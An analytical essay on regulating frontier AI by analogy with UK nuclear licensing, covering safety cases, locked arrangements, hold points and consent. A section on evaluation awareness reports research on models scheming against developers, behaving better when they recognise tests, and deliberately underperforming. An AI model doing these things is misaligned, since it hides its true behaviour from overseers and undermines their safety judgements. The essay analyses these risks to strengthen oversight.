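These recommendations depend on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, but they can judge a company's practices more easily than they could write detailed rules. The few frontier companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

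Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. They would consider a rules-heavy approach if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could write them down, if outsiders such as academics could innovate as well as developers can, and if legal certainty were a main aim of policy. On balance, they did not think these conditions held in 2024.

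American nuclear regulation moved the other way, starting with detailed rules. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. The early regulators knew more than the industry because the American military had developed the technology. AI regulators know less than the industry, which is one reason not to begin with detailed rules.

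The paper argues for how to choose between kinds of regulation but doesn't compare accident rates under them. Its recommendations are close to the British nuclear licence, although it discusses only the American nuclear case. Its most important assumption is that regulators can judge practices more easily than they can write rules, which is somewhat at odds with its account of elicitation. If only a developer's staff know how to bring out a model's abilities, an official who reads a report that a test found no danger can't easily tell whether the model was harmless or the test was weak. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators call in outside experts, who would need extensive access to the model.

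### One duty drafted both ways

The difference is easier to see in a particular duty, such as testing a model for dangerous cyber capability. A prescriptive version might read as follows:

> Before releasing a model, the developer must run version 1 of the national cyber test, giving the model ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks. If the model solves more than half of the tasks, the developer must not release it.

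A version in the style of the nuclear licence might read:

> The developer must make and implement adequate arrangements for finding out whether its models could carry out serious cyberattacks or help others do so, and for deciding which safeguards each result requires. It must submit for approval any part of these arrangements that the regulator specifies, and must not change an approved part without further approval.

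Both drafts are illustrations, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly the first could become outdated. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* described an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and had then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch.

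A cyber test could remain useful for more or less time than a mathematics test. If it lasted about as long, a legislature that passed the prescriptive version in July 2025, with a threshold ten times the best score at the time, would find the leading model far above that threshold little more than a year later. The law would forbid the model's release even if new safeguards had made it acceptably safe. Raising the threshold wouldn't help for long, because a saturated test can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

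| What happens | Fixed test | Adequate arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models solve nearly every task | The test stays in force until someone amends the rule | The developer must find a harder test |
| Reviewers find errors in the tasks | The developer must keep using the faulty version | The developer can correct them |
| New tools bring more out of the same model | The test may understate the danger | The developer must include the tools in its tests |
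| The developer wants a looser threshold | It has to persuade the lawmakers | It can loosen the threshold if it is not locked and the result is still adequate |

The last row favours the fixed test. The other three favour arrangements, but only while the developer can change them without the regulator's approval. If the regulator had approved the exact list of tasks, the developer would need fresh approval to replace even a saturated or faulty test. Requiring approval for changes can therefore bring back the problem that the flexible wording was meant to solve.

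It would be better to lock the threshold and its consequences and leave the choice of tasks open. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) contains a possible template for the locked part. It defines three tiers of cyber capability by what a model can do. At the highest tier, a model with tools can, without human help, either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal. A definition like this should outlast any particular test, though someone still has to decide whether a model meets it.

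Condition 24 of the nuclear licence already offers a compromise for the unlocked tasks. ONR can require copies of operating instructions, and of any later alterations, within a time it specifies. An AI regulator could require the same for test suites. The developer could then replace a worn-out test immediately, and the regulator would know about the change.

### California, the EU and OpenAI's framework

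California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes a company's own procedures enforceable, which is much of the first step in nuclear licensing. But it does not let a regulator reject a framework as inadequate, and it does not require approval of changes.

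The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act lets the European Commission fine companies and, in some cases, restrict a model. Under the Code, signatories write a safety and security framework, which should be state of the art. This is closer to the nuclear requirement for "adequate" arrangements, because it sets a standard that the framework has to meet.

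OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both purposes. It covers risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI considers acceptable, the company will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

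Some of OpenAI's commitments are loose. It says it "may" obtain input from independent evaluators, so it could presumably comply without consulting any. Its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. This may honestly reflect how little anyone knows about measuring those risks. But a legal duty to follow the framework adds little where the framework leaves OpenAI free to choose. A regulator with a power like ONR's could say that arrangements without independent testing were inadequate.

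OpenAI also makes the changes itself, without needing a regulator's approval. Senior staff can propose them, and the company's legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so outsiders may not learn of a weaker safeguard until a month after it has taken effect.

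The company keeps a second document, its Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond the law. This is sensible, since the company could be penalised for breaking its own rules, but it shows that letting developers write their own duties has a weakness. A developer has a reason to promise only the minimum in the enforceable document and put more ambitious promises elsewhere. Condition 17 would make this harder because it covers the management systems a company actually uses for safety, whatever it calls the documents.

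### What a lock would have changed at Anthropic

The AI developer Anthropic put a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the new version dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy was voluntary, so the company could change it on its own authority.

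Under a licence with the nuclear wording, the outcome would have depended first on whether the regulator had asked to approve the pause pledge. If it had approved the pledge, Anthropic would have had to submit the proposed change to the regulator. The old pledge would have remained in force until the regulator decided, and developing a model in breach of it would have been an offence. The regulator could have accepted all or part of the change, or refused it. A duty only to publish changes, like California's, would have given the public an explanation without delaying the new policy.

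Anthropic would have had a serious argument for the change. If it paused while less careful companies continued, the public might be no safer. The argument would be weaker if every licensed developer were bound by the same pledge, though foreign developers could still continue. A regulator could at least hear evidence about competitors before deciding, and apply its decision to the whole domestic industry.

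Anthropic might also have been less willing to make a strong pledge if it could not withdraw it later. The nuclear licence addresses this problem by requiring arrangements to be adequate, so a regulator could insist on a pause rule whether or not the company volunteered one. But the regulator would then largely decide the content of the rule, and the company would no longer just be writing its own procedures.

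### The cost of approving every change

The experience of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) suggests that an AI regulator should use locks sparingly. ONR's *Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans* (2025) recommended removing the lock on emergency plans at 15 licensed sites, mainly former reactors and sites that handle low-level waste. ONR's predecessor had required their operators to submit top-level emergency plans for approval, so every later amendment needed approval too.

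Each approval typically involved one or more specialists, a site or project inspector, a review by a more senior official and a director's signature. ONR had to follow this process regardless of how much the amendment mattered for safety. The sites had very little spent fuel and no significant potential for a nuclear chain reaction, and the remaining hazard was mainly to workers on the site. The report concluded that the process took disproportionate time and that such formal powers should usually be reserved for activities with significant risk, novelty and complexity.

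Although the lock has been removed, the operators must still have adequate emergency arrangements. ONR continues to inspect these arrangements and watch emergency exercises, and it typically visits the sites once a quarter. It can also restore the lock by issuing a new specification.

The nuclear criterion gives mixed results for AI. Frontier models are novel and possibly very dangerous, which favours locking some of the arrangements. But developers change their methods much more often than an old reactor site changes its emergency plan, so each locked arrangement would lead to more applications for changes. A regulator could reasonably lock the pause rule and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities at first, then unlock them if handling the applications took too much staff time.

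### Objections to self-written duties

People should be able to tell in advance what is a crime, and "adequate" is a vague standard. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give companies less certainty and can lead to arbitrary decisions, but argue that companies with millions of customers and market values in the billions can handle it. That may be true, but it does little for an engineer who faces prison. A better answer is that the company has to worry about whether the written steps were adequate, and an engineer can usually tell whether she has skipped one. A statute could make this explicit by limiting personal liability to people who knowingly departed from the arrangements. The regulator's approval of the arrangements would also reduce the uncertainty, but not remove it.

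Companies can fall into box-ticking even when they write their own arrangements, though critics usually associate it with prescriptive rules. A developer might perform every test in its plan without asking whether the tests could still detect a dangerous model. Rehearsals might solve this problem, but more paperwork would not. Nuclear operators demonstrate their emergency plans in exercises. Similarly, a regulator could give the developer's testers a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether they found it.

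The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tests that the model will pass, and not to try very hard to bring out its abilities. ONR can specify extra tests under condition 29, but the licensee carries them out itself, so an AI version would probably need to give independent testers the right to work on the model directly. The testers would need enough time, computing power and help from the developer's staff to try the elicitation methods that the developer uses when it wants the model to do well.

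## Safety cases as the basis for permission

Before the regulator permits a release, someone has to explain why the test results mean the model is safe enough. Under the nuclear licence, the company has to provide this kind of explanation in a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions.

### What conditions 14 and 15 require

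Condition 14 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handbook requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. The cases must justify safety in every phase of the installation's life, from design to decommissioning, and ONR can demand copies. Condition 15 requires arrangements for reviewing the cases periodically. ONR can also direct the licensee to reassess safety and report the results.

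Both conditions deal with procedures. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, explains that condition 23 creates the duty to have an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety. The case must also identify the limits within which the plant must run. The guide replaced two earlier ones in June 2026, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the change as part of an effort to make safety cases practical documents again.

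Condition 14 matters because ONR's consents rest on the safety case, although the condition doesn't stop any work by itself. ONR says its system puts the onus on the company to justify each permissioned activity with a safety case. The inspector therefore doesn't have to prove that an activity would be dangerous to withhold consent; the company has to show that it is safe enough.

At the design stage, a safety case consists mostly of intentions and principles, but by the time the plant operates it needs developed arguments and evidence. ONR expects an adequate case for each stage before that stage begins. It also expects the company to point out the weaknesses and optimistic assumptions in its own case.

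An AI developer could follow the same pattern. In its safety case before training, the developer might predict what the model will be able to do and explain how the company will protect the weights. In its case before release, it would replace the predictions with test results.

Nuclear licensees normally review their safety cases at least every ten years. The review compares the plant with current standards, so a licensee can't pass merely by showing that nothing has changed since the last review.

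### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is an assertion about safety, evidence is the facts that support it, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. One example in ONR's guide is the claim that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. The evidence might be calculations, experiments and operating records. ONR doesn't require any particular layout or notation.

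Suppose an AI developer wants to offer a model to the public from its own servers, and the regulator is worried about biological weapons. A very short, invented case about that one risk might read:

- Claim: for the next year, the model will not significantly help people without biological training to make a dangerous pathogen.
- Argument: such people fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill, so a model that doesn't improve their laboratory work doesn't significantly help them.
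- Evidence: in a trial with harmless microbes, novices who used the model completed no more laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet.

The evidence could be accurate and the claim still false. Laboratory skill might not be the main obstacle. The trial might have been too small to detect a moderate improvement, or the volunteers might have tried less hard than someone who wanted a weapon. Better tools might make the same model more useful within the year. A reviewer can raise each of these objections because the developer has written down the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If the developer had submitted only the trial results, the regulator would have had to guess how they were meant to support the claim.

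### Four kinds of argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a safety case must state its scope, the conditions under which it holds. The paper sketches a case for a model open to anyone with a free account, with a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

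They describe four ways to argue that a model will not cause serious harm, which they take from earlier work by Joshua Clymer and others. The last column of the table adds an obvious weakness of each.

| Argument | What the developer claims | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried | Testers miss an ability, or new tools add one |
| Control | Safeguards around the model would prevent the harm | A user or the model gets round them |
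| Trustworthiness | The model could cause harm but reliably doesn't | It behaves differently outside the tests |
| Deference | Other AI systems have verified that it is safe | Nobody has shown that those systems are reliable |

The invented case about pathogens relies on inability. Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments in 2024, but that these would stop working as models gained dangerous abilities. Developers would then need one of the other three kinds of argument, which had no well-established methods.

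A regulator that defers to a safety case also needs to know who wrote it. ONR expects nuclear companies to say where they have used AI to draft or analyse a safety case, and to check the output. An AI regulator would have even more reason to expect the same, because a developer might use a model to help write the case for releasing that same model.

### From sharing information to granting licences

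Buhl and colleagues describe several ways a regulator could use safety cases. The mildest is to require developers to submit them without giving the regulator power to block a release. Officials would learn how to review the cases and could use that knowledge to write rules for less advanced models. The government could add enforcement powers later if the evidence of serious risk grew.

If the law already requires developers to manage risk, as it does in the European Union, the regulator could use safety cases to judge whether a developer has done enough. After an accident, a court or regulator could also use the case to decide whether the developer had been negligent. In the strictest version, the regulator must accept a safety case before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues cite nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways as precedents, though in Britain the detailed nuclear safety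 report can come after the licence.

They conclude that frontier AI suits safety cases better than detailed rules, largely for the reasons Schuett and colleagues gave for preferring principles. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement shouldn't count as independent support. As developers built more capable models, regulators could turn the best practices in earlier safety cases into rules for later models about as capable as the ones those cases covered.

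Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing a safety case takes a lot of staff time and depends on judgement, so a weak case may pass. They add that the public may not be able to check the decision if the case is long, technical and partly secret. They also report little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

They advise that decision-makers shouldn't rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, but needn't wait for better safeguards before using the cases to inform decisions. These two pieces of advice are compatible if the regulator gives more weight to a failed safety case than to a successful one. If a developer can't produce a convincing argument, the regulator already has a reason to refuse permission. A convincing argument is weaker grounds for granting it, because nobody yet knows how often such arguments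 are wrong.

### What AI safety cases have left out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write from the older field of safety assurance, which deals with systems such as aircraft and reactors. They find that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case", the basic idea and some of the notation, and justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries. But if the AI version drops the techniques other industries rely on, those industries' experience no longer supports it.

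Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. The developer builds a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to deploy. By contrast, engineers base the safety case for an aircraft engine both on tests and on the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm.

For AI, Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. They use knowledge about weapons as an example. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the dataset is too large to remove everything. It can then use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, it can add further training. Some risk will remain, and a named person or organisation has to decide whether to accept it. The developer would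 keep a hazard log of each danger and the action taken.

Feakins and colleagues also object to particular AI proposals. One template places evidence directly beneath a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Another proposal would turn successful cases into fixed standards, although safety cases exist partly to avoid rigid rules. A third would have reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them.

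The criticism about timing is convincing, and condition 14 supports it by requiring a justification for every phase. OpenAI itself has proposed safety cases before training continues. The objection to risk cases is weaker, because a developer that wants to sell its model has a strong reason to overlook bad news. An opposing document could therefore be useful even if the military found it unnecessary.

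Feakins and colleagues outline a safety case covering weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour. It follows each danger through development, release and later monitoring, with many of the supporting results given only as "X%". Placeholders are reasonable in an illustration of structure, but they mean the outline doesn't show whether anyone could produce figures good enough to satisfy a regulator.

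### Evidence about reactors and evidence about models

In a reactor safety case, engineers can use physics to calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump stops, maintenance records to estimate how often pumps stop, and the history of similar reactors to check both. Probabilistic safety analysis combines such figures. If a fault occurs once in 100 years, and the system that should deal with it fails once in 10,000 attempts, an accident should occur about once in a million years. The calculation can be wrong, for instance if the same flood causes the fault and disables the safety system, but engineers know to look for such links.

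An AI model has no parts with known failure rates that an analyst could combine in this way. Buhl and colleagues list what a developer can use instead, including tests of dangerous capabilities, trial deployments, forecasts, expert opinion and the company's own emergency plans. Specialists disagree about how much the capability tests prove. Experience with an earlier model helps less than experience with an earlier reactor, because the new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't.

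AI developers can copy a model and run thousands of tests at once, which nobody can do with a reactor, but even many tests support only modest claims about rare events. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, standard statistics allow 95% confidence that it would comply with fewer than about three in 1,000. If a million such requests arrived in a year, it might still comply with up to 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers search for unusual ones, and others can copy any method that works.

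### When a model recognises the test

A pump performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make the model look safer than it is.

Feakins and colleagues cite a result that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published in September 2025. Training models to recall and reason about written safety rules before acting reduced the rate of scheming, which means secretly working against what the developer wants, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues treat this result as an implicit argument that the developer has reduced a risk, and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk.

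That would be premature. OpenAI and Apollo also found that the models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, and that the models acted covertly less often when they thought they were in one. The researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

A model that recognises some of its tests could misbehave much more often in use than in testing. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at rate *u* in the others, the testers will measure a rate of *m* = (1 − *a*) × *u*. To take invented figures, a model that recognises 90% of its tests and misbehaves in 1% of all of them has a *u* of 10%. If it never mistook real work for a test, it would misbehave ten times as often in use as in testing. A regulator therefore can't interpret a low measured rate without some estimate of *a*.

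The obvious way to estimate *a* is to read what the model writes while it works through a problem, but the model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the writing may become harder to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. A safety case that relied on reading this reasoning would then need a new review, even if every test score had stayed the same.

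Developers could look for signs of recognition inside the model instead of in its writing. The outline by Feakins and colleagues includes such evidence but again leaves the percentage blank. Buhl and colleagues expected safety cases to depend increasingly on understanding how models work internally, and noted that even the developers lacked that understanding in 2024.

Evaluation awareness weakens trustworthiness arguments most, because they depend on good behaviour in tests. It can also undermine inability arguments if a model deliberately performs badly. Control arguments are less affected, because testers can instruct a model to attack the safeguards and see whether they hold. But the testers still have to make sure the model is using its full ability.

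### Numerical risk levels

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, sets two levels for each of several risks. ONR considers a risk above the upper one, the basic safety level, unacceptable. Below the lower one, the regulatory focus level, inspectors shouldn't press for improvements, provided the estimate is credible. Two examples concern deaths from radiation accidents:

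| Yearly risk | Basic safety level | Regulatory focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident that eventually kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

These levels have no legal status. Operators must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and an existing plant whose risk is above the basic level may keep running for a while if nothing practicable would make it safer in the short term. ONR then expects a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Without one, inspectors should consider shutting the plant down or restricting its operation.

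ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) proposes renaming the figures from "numerical targets" to "risk indicators". According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation ran until 18 September and the final version should appear in December 2026. Companies have used the older targets to support their safety cases. For example, EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR reactor design compares the results of its probabilistic analysis with them.

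Buhl and colleagues suggest a comparable figure for AI, though only as an illustration. They call a risk unacceptable if a system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. This is much stricter than ONR's basic safety level for 100 deaths, since it allows one-hundredth of the frequency for an event only ten times as deadly. It also applies to a single AI system, whereas ONR's figure covers a whole site, so a regulator would have to decide whether to allow the full risk for each of a company's models.

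OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage defines how severe an incident must be, but not what probability of such an incident would be acceptable.

Showing that a model meets such a figure is harder. Engineers cannot observe a reactor for ten million years, but they can estimate the risk from failures they have observed. An AI developer would have to multiply guesses about attackers, safeguards and the model's behaviour, and the result could look much more exact than it was. Buhl and colleagues suggest starting with broad objectives or capability thresholds and moving towards direct measures of risk as the methods improve.

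Extreme harms create another difficulty because, as Feakins and colleagues observe, any chance of human extinction makes the severity seem infinite. They suggest that the principle of reasonable practicability eases the problem, but it doesn't do so by itself. Weighing a precaution's cost against an infinite harm would justify any precaution that reduced the chance of that harm. Someone would still have to put a finite value on the harm or decide which probabilities are too small to count.

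ONR's advice on uncertainty is probably more useful to an AI regulator than its numbers. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard. An AI regulator following this advice would first ask what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and would give less weight to an estimate that they would fail very rarely.

### When nobody can write an adequate case

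One answer is to refuse permission. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can write an adequate safety case. Developers who lack a method for writing one then have a strong reason to pay for the missing research. If a regulator waived the requirement whenever it proved difficult, it would exempt the models that worried people most.

The main objection to requiring a safety case before granting permission is that some of the evidence may come only from running the model. A developer can't learn whether a safeguard withstands determined attackers without letting somebody attack it. A ban until that evidence exists might also last indefinitely, while foreign competitors built similar models with less care.

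The regulator's other option is to allow a limited activity that would produce the evidence. It might refuse a public release but let 50 vetted testers use the model for three months on isolated computers. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications if they can't justify a general release.

Nuclear practice offers some guidance on how to limit such permission. If a periodic review finds that a licensee can't justify operating until the next review, ONR still requires an adequate case for the time being. The licensee also needs a plan for a safe and timely shutdown, a way to manage the uncertainty until then, and any further research this requires. In its draft principles, ONR asks how a company that wants to run a higher risk for a while would monitor the plant and reverse the step if something went wrong. ONR also says that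 a short duration should never be the only justification, and warns inspectors about companies that keep extending the period.

So even the limited activity needs its own, narrower safety case. For the 50 testers, the developer would have to show that the isolation would hold, that nobody could steal the weights and that staff could stop the model. The developer should also say in advance what question the trial should answer and what result would end it. Otherwise, repeated extensions could turn a three-month trial into a permanent release.

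The nuclear precedent for temporary operation mostly concerns existing plants, where the hazard may remain after shutdown. A developer that hasn't yet trained its model can avoid the hazard by not starting. The argument for temporary permission is therefore stronger when somebody discovers a flaw in a model that many people already use and withdrawing it immediately might cause harm. For a new model, the regulator could reasonably refuse general release and permit a contained trial. If the developer couldn't justify the trial, the regulator should refuse that too, even though some of the missing evidence might then never become available.

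## Hold points and consent in training and deployment

A regulator can refuse permission only when the developer has to stop and ask for it. Nuclear engineers call this stage a hold point, and work may not continue past it until a named person or body agrees. Conditions 19, 21 and 30 let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) require its consent when a licensee builds a plant, tests it or restarts it after maintenance.

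### Building, testing and restarting a plant

Under condition 19 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handbook, a licensee that builds new plant must, where appropriate, divide the work into stages and document why it is safe. ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before starting a stage. It can also direct the licensee to halt partway through a stage, and the licensee then needs consent to resume.

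Condition 21 applies the same scheme to commissioning, in which the licensee makes newly built plant operational and checks that it performs as the design assumed. The licensee must appoint qualified people to control, witness and record the tests, and must keep full results of every test. Until it has finished the relevant stage, it may run the plant only for commissioning. Before normal operation, it needs a safety case that takes account of every modification since construction began, including those prompted by the tests. ONR can require the licensee to submit that case and forbid operation until ONR consents.

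An AI regulator would have good reason to copy the rule about modifications. A developer may change the data or the training method partway through training and end up with a different model from the one it planned. A similar rule would require the developer's case for release to describe the model it actually trained.

Condition 30 requires the licensee to shut down a plant when its maintenance schedule calls for it. If ONR has specified that the plant needs consent to restart, the licensee must get that consent first. ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) describes a recent example. In March 1996 ONR's predecessor specified that the reactor needed consent after each planned shutdown, and the operator, EDF, still has to request it about every 18 months. In November 2025, ONR went through the planned work with EDF. EDF shut the reactor down on 22 May 2026, and ONR's specialists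 then examined the fuel, metal structures, control systems, buildings and radiation protection. They met EDF on 25 June to review whether the plant was ready, and in July the project inspector's report recommended consent.

The inspectors were willing to leave a question unanswered. As the reactor shut down, an alarm had indicated a loose part in one of the steam generators. EDF searched the generator and found no loose part, no damage and no clear cause for the alarm. ONR accepted that the existing safety case covered a restart, with extra guidance for the operators. EDF also committed to completing the four remaining leak tests before or during the return to service.

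AI developers will also find odd results that they can't explain. But EDF could search the steam generator for a missing piece of metal, and its engineers knew what damage such a piece would leave. A developer that looked for the cause of a model's strange behaviour and found nothing would have much less reason to feel reassured.

### The licensee's hold points and the regulator's

The licensee, NNB Generation Company (NNB GenCo), is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. It has divided the project into stages separated by hold points, and ONR has chosen some that the company cannot pass without ONR's permission.

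ONR (2018) describes how the company released its hold point for the concrete base of the first reactor. Staff compiled the evidence and a list of remaining actions in a review document, and an internal oversight team concurred. The nuclear safety committee discussed the release on 9 October 2018, a hold point panel met and recommended it on 17 October, and the board approved it on 2 November. ONR checked that the company had followed this process rigorously and made its own assessment of the design and the site.

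ONR can control a stage through what it calls primary powers, by specifying under the licence that the stage needs its consent. It can also use derived powers, which come from the licensee's own arrangements. If those arrangements provide for ONR's agreement at some stage, the licensee can't proceed without it, because the licence obliges the licensee to follow its own arrangements. ONR used derived powers to add a hold point for the pumping station at Hinkley Point C, because it expected a long gap between two of its formal consents.

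An AI licence could divide the work similarly. A developer might set 20 hold points for a new model and release most of them through its own safety panel, while the regulator reserved three or four for itself. The regulator would still need to inspect how the panel reached its decisions, because the developer, which employs the panel, would usually want to go ahead.

### Hinkley Point C from licence to reactor vessel

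When ONR granted the site licence in 2012, the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, stressed that it did not permit EDF to start building safety-related plant, according to The Independent's *EDF wins site licence to build first new nuclear power station*. The main permissions came one by one over the following years.

| Date | Step | Form of permission |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | ONR grants the site licence | Licence |
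| October 2016 | ONR names the first reactor's concrete base as a step that needs consent | Specification |
| March 2017 | First concrete that matters for nuclear safety | Consent |
| July 2018 | Pumping station | Agreement under derived powers |
| November 2018 | Concrete base of the first reactor | Consent |
| November 2022 | First reactor vessel leaves its French factory | Flexible permissioning |
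| July 2023 | ONR names the vessel's installation as a step that needs consent | Specification |
| November 2024 | Installation of the first vessel | Consent |
| June 2026 (announced) | Installation of the second vessel | Flexible permissioning |

The March 2017 consent covered some underground galleries (ONR, 2017). The base, which came later, mattered more because it supports the reactor building, the fuel building and four safety buildings. Once the concrete has set, it fixes how much space these buildings have and how they respond to an earthquake. ONR's inspectors therefore asked whether pouring it would rule out safety improvements that the unfinished design might still need. They concluded that the remaining risk of this was acceptably small.

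World Nuclear News' *Consent granted for Hinkley nuclear island concrete* reports that NNB GenCo formally asked for consent in November 2018 and that ONR announced its decision on the 23rd of that month. ONR therefore took little more than three weeks at most to decide on the formal request. It could decide so quickly because it had named the hold point two years earlier and had been assessing the design, the company and the site in the meantime. Speed mattered because a late decision can leave many people waiting. A later phase, the fitting-out of the first reactor's buildings, needed up to 4,000 workers at its peak, according to NucNet's *Regulator gives go-ahead for next phase of work at Hinkley Point C* (2022).

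ONR also required consent to install the reactor vessel, a steel container weighing almost 500 tonnes. In ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the project inspector explains that the main dangers of the move were injuries to workers and damage to the vessel or nearby equipment. These alone would probably not have justified a formal consent. But the factory had had quality problems earlier, and a Japanese supplier's records for some steel forgings contained irregularities. ONR wanted these doubts resolved before the vessel was installed. It also wanted to publish the reasons for its confidence in such a vital component, and a formal consent came with a public report.

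Even then, ONR let some work wait. The licensee had listed 20 open points when the vessel left the factory. Six were still open at installation, and ONR accepted that the licensee could finish them before a later round of hot tests. Work can therefore continue past a hold point before all the evidence is in, provided the regulator can say which evidence the next step depends on and when the rest is due.

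For the second vessel, ONR relied on its experience with the first and needed only one readiness inspection. According to ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026), this took much less time. But the two reactors have the same design, whereas each new frontier model is more like a first reactor because the developer builds it to do things the previous model couldn't.

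ONR has also begun to look at commissioning. Its *Hinkley Point C* (2026) records a May inspection of how the company governs commissioning, which ONR rated green. ONR was thus examining how the company makes decisions as well as the plant.

### From notification to preapproval

The most direct way to create a similar system for AI would be to extend duties that governments had already begun to impose. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from four duties: to notify the government before a frontier training run, to describe the model's security, to report large data centres, and to share the results of safety tests. Each duty would become stricter as models became more capable.

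Developers would first have to submit a risk assessment instead of only notifying the regulator. In it, the developer would make a structured case that the training run was acceptably safe, and describe the abilities it expected the model to have, its own security measures and its testing plans. Independent assessors could comment on the assessment. Later, the regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator wasn't satisfied that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead.

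The duty to share test results would develop in parallel. Independent bodies would start to carry out the tests, and eventually the regulator could block deployment of a high-risk model or require more tests, safeguards or training first. Belfield would allow testing during training as well as afterwards. Governments could enforce these rules by letting only companies that comply accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

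Belfield expects preapproval to add little work, because companies already plan frontier runs carefully and only a few companies do them, once or twice a year. That may be right about the paperwork, but waiting for an answer is a larger burden, and Belfield doesn't estimate it. The scheme also relies on training compute, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could greatly weaken the case for it.

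Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes more hold points, but for a very different setting. The report imagines that the US government has taken all development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. It takes no position on whether the government should do so. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve progress at four kinds of checkpoint:

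- before pretraining, once the plans are final;
- after pretraining, before the further training that shapes how the model behaves;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project, with the option of allowing some uses and not others;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse says the project should apply this standard strictly, but that it may be impossible to write a watertight case for a very advanced model before training it. The report accepts that pauses are therefore likely to be necessary.

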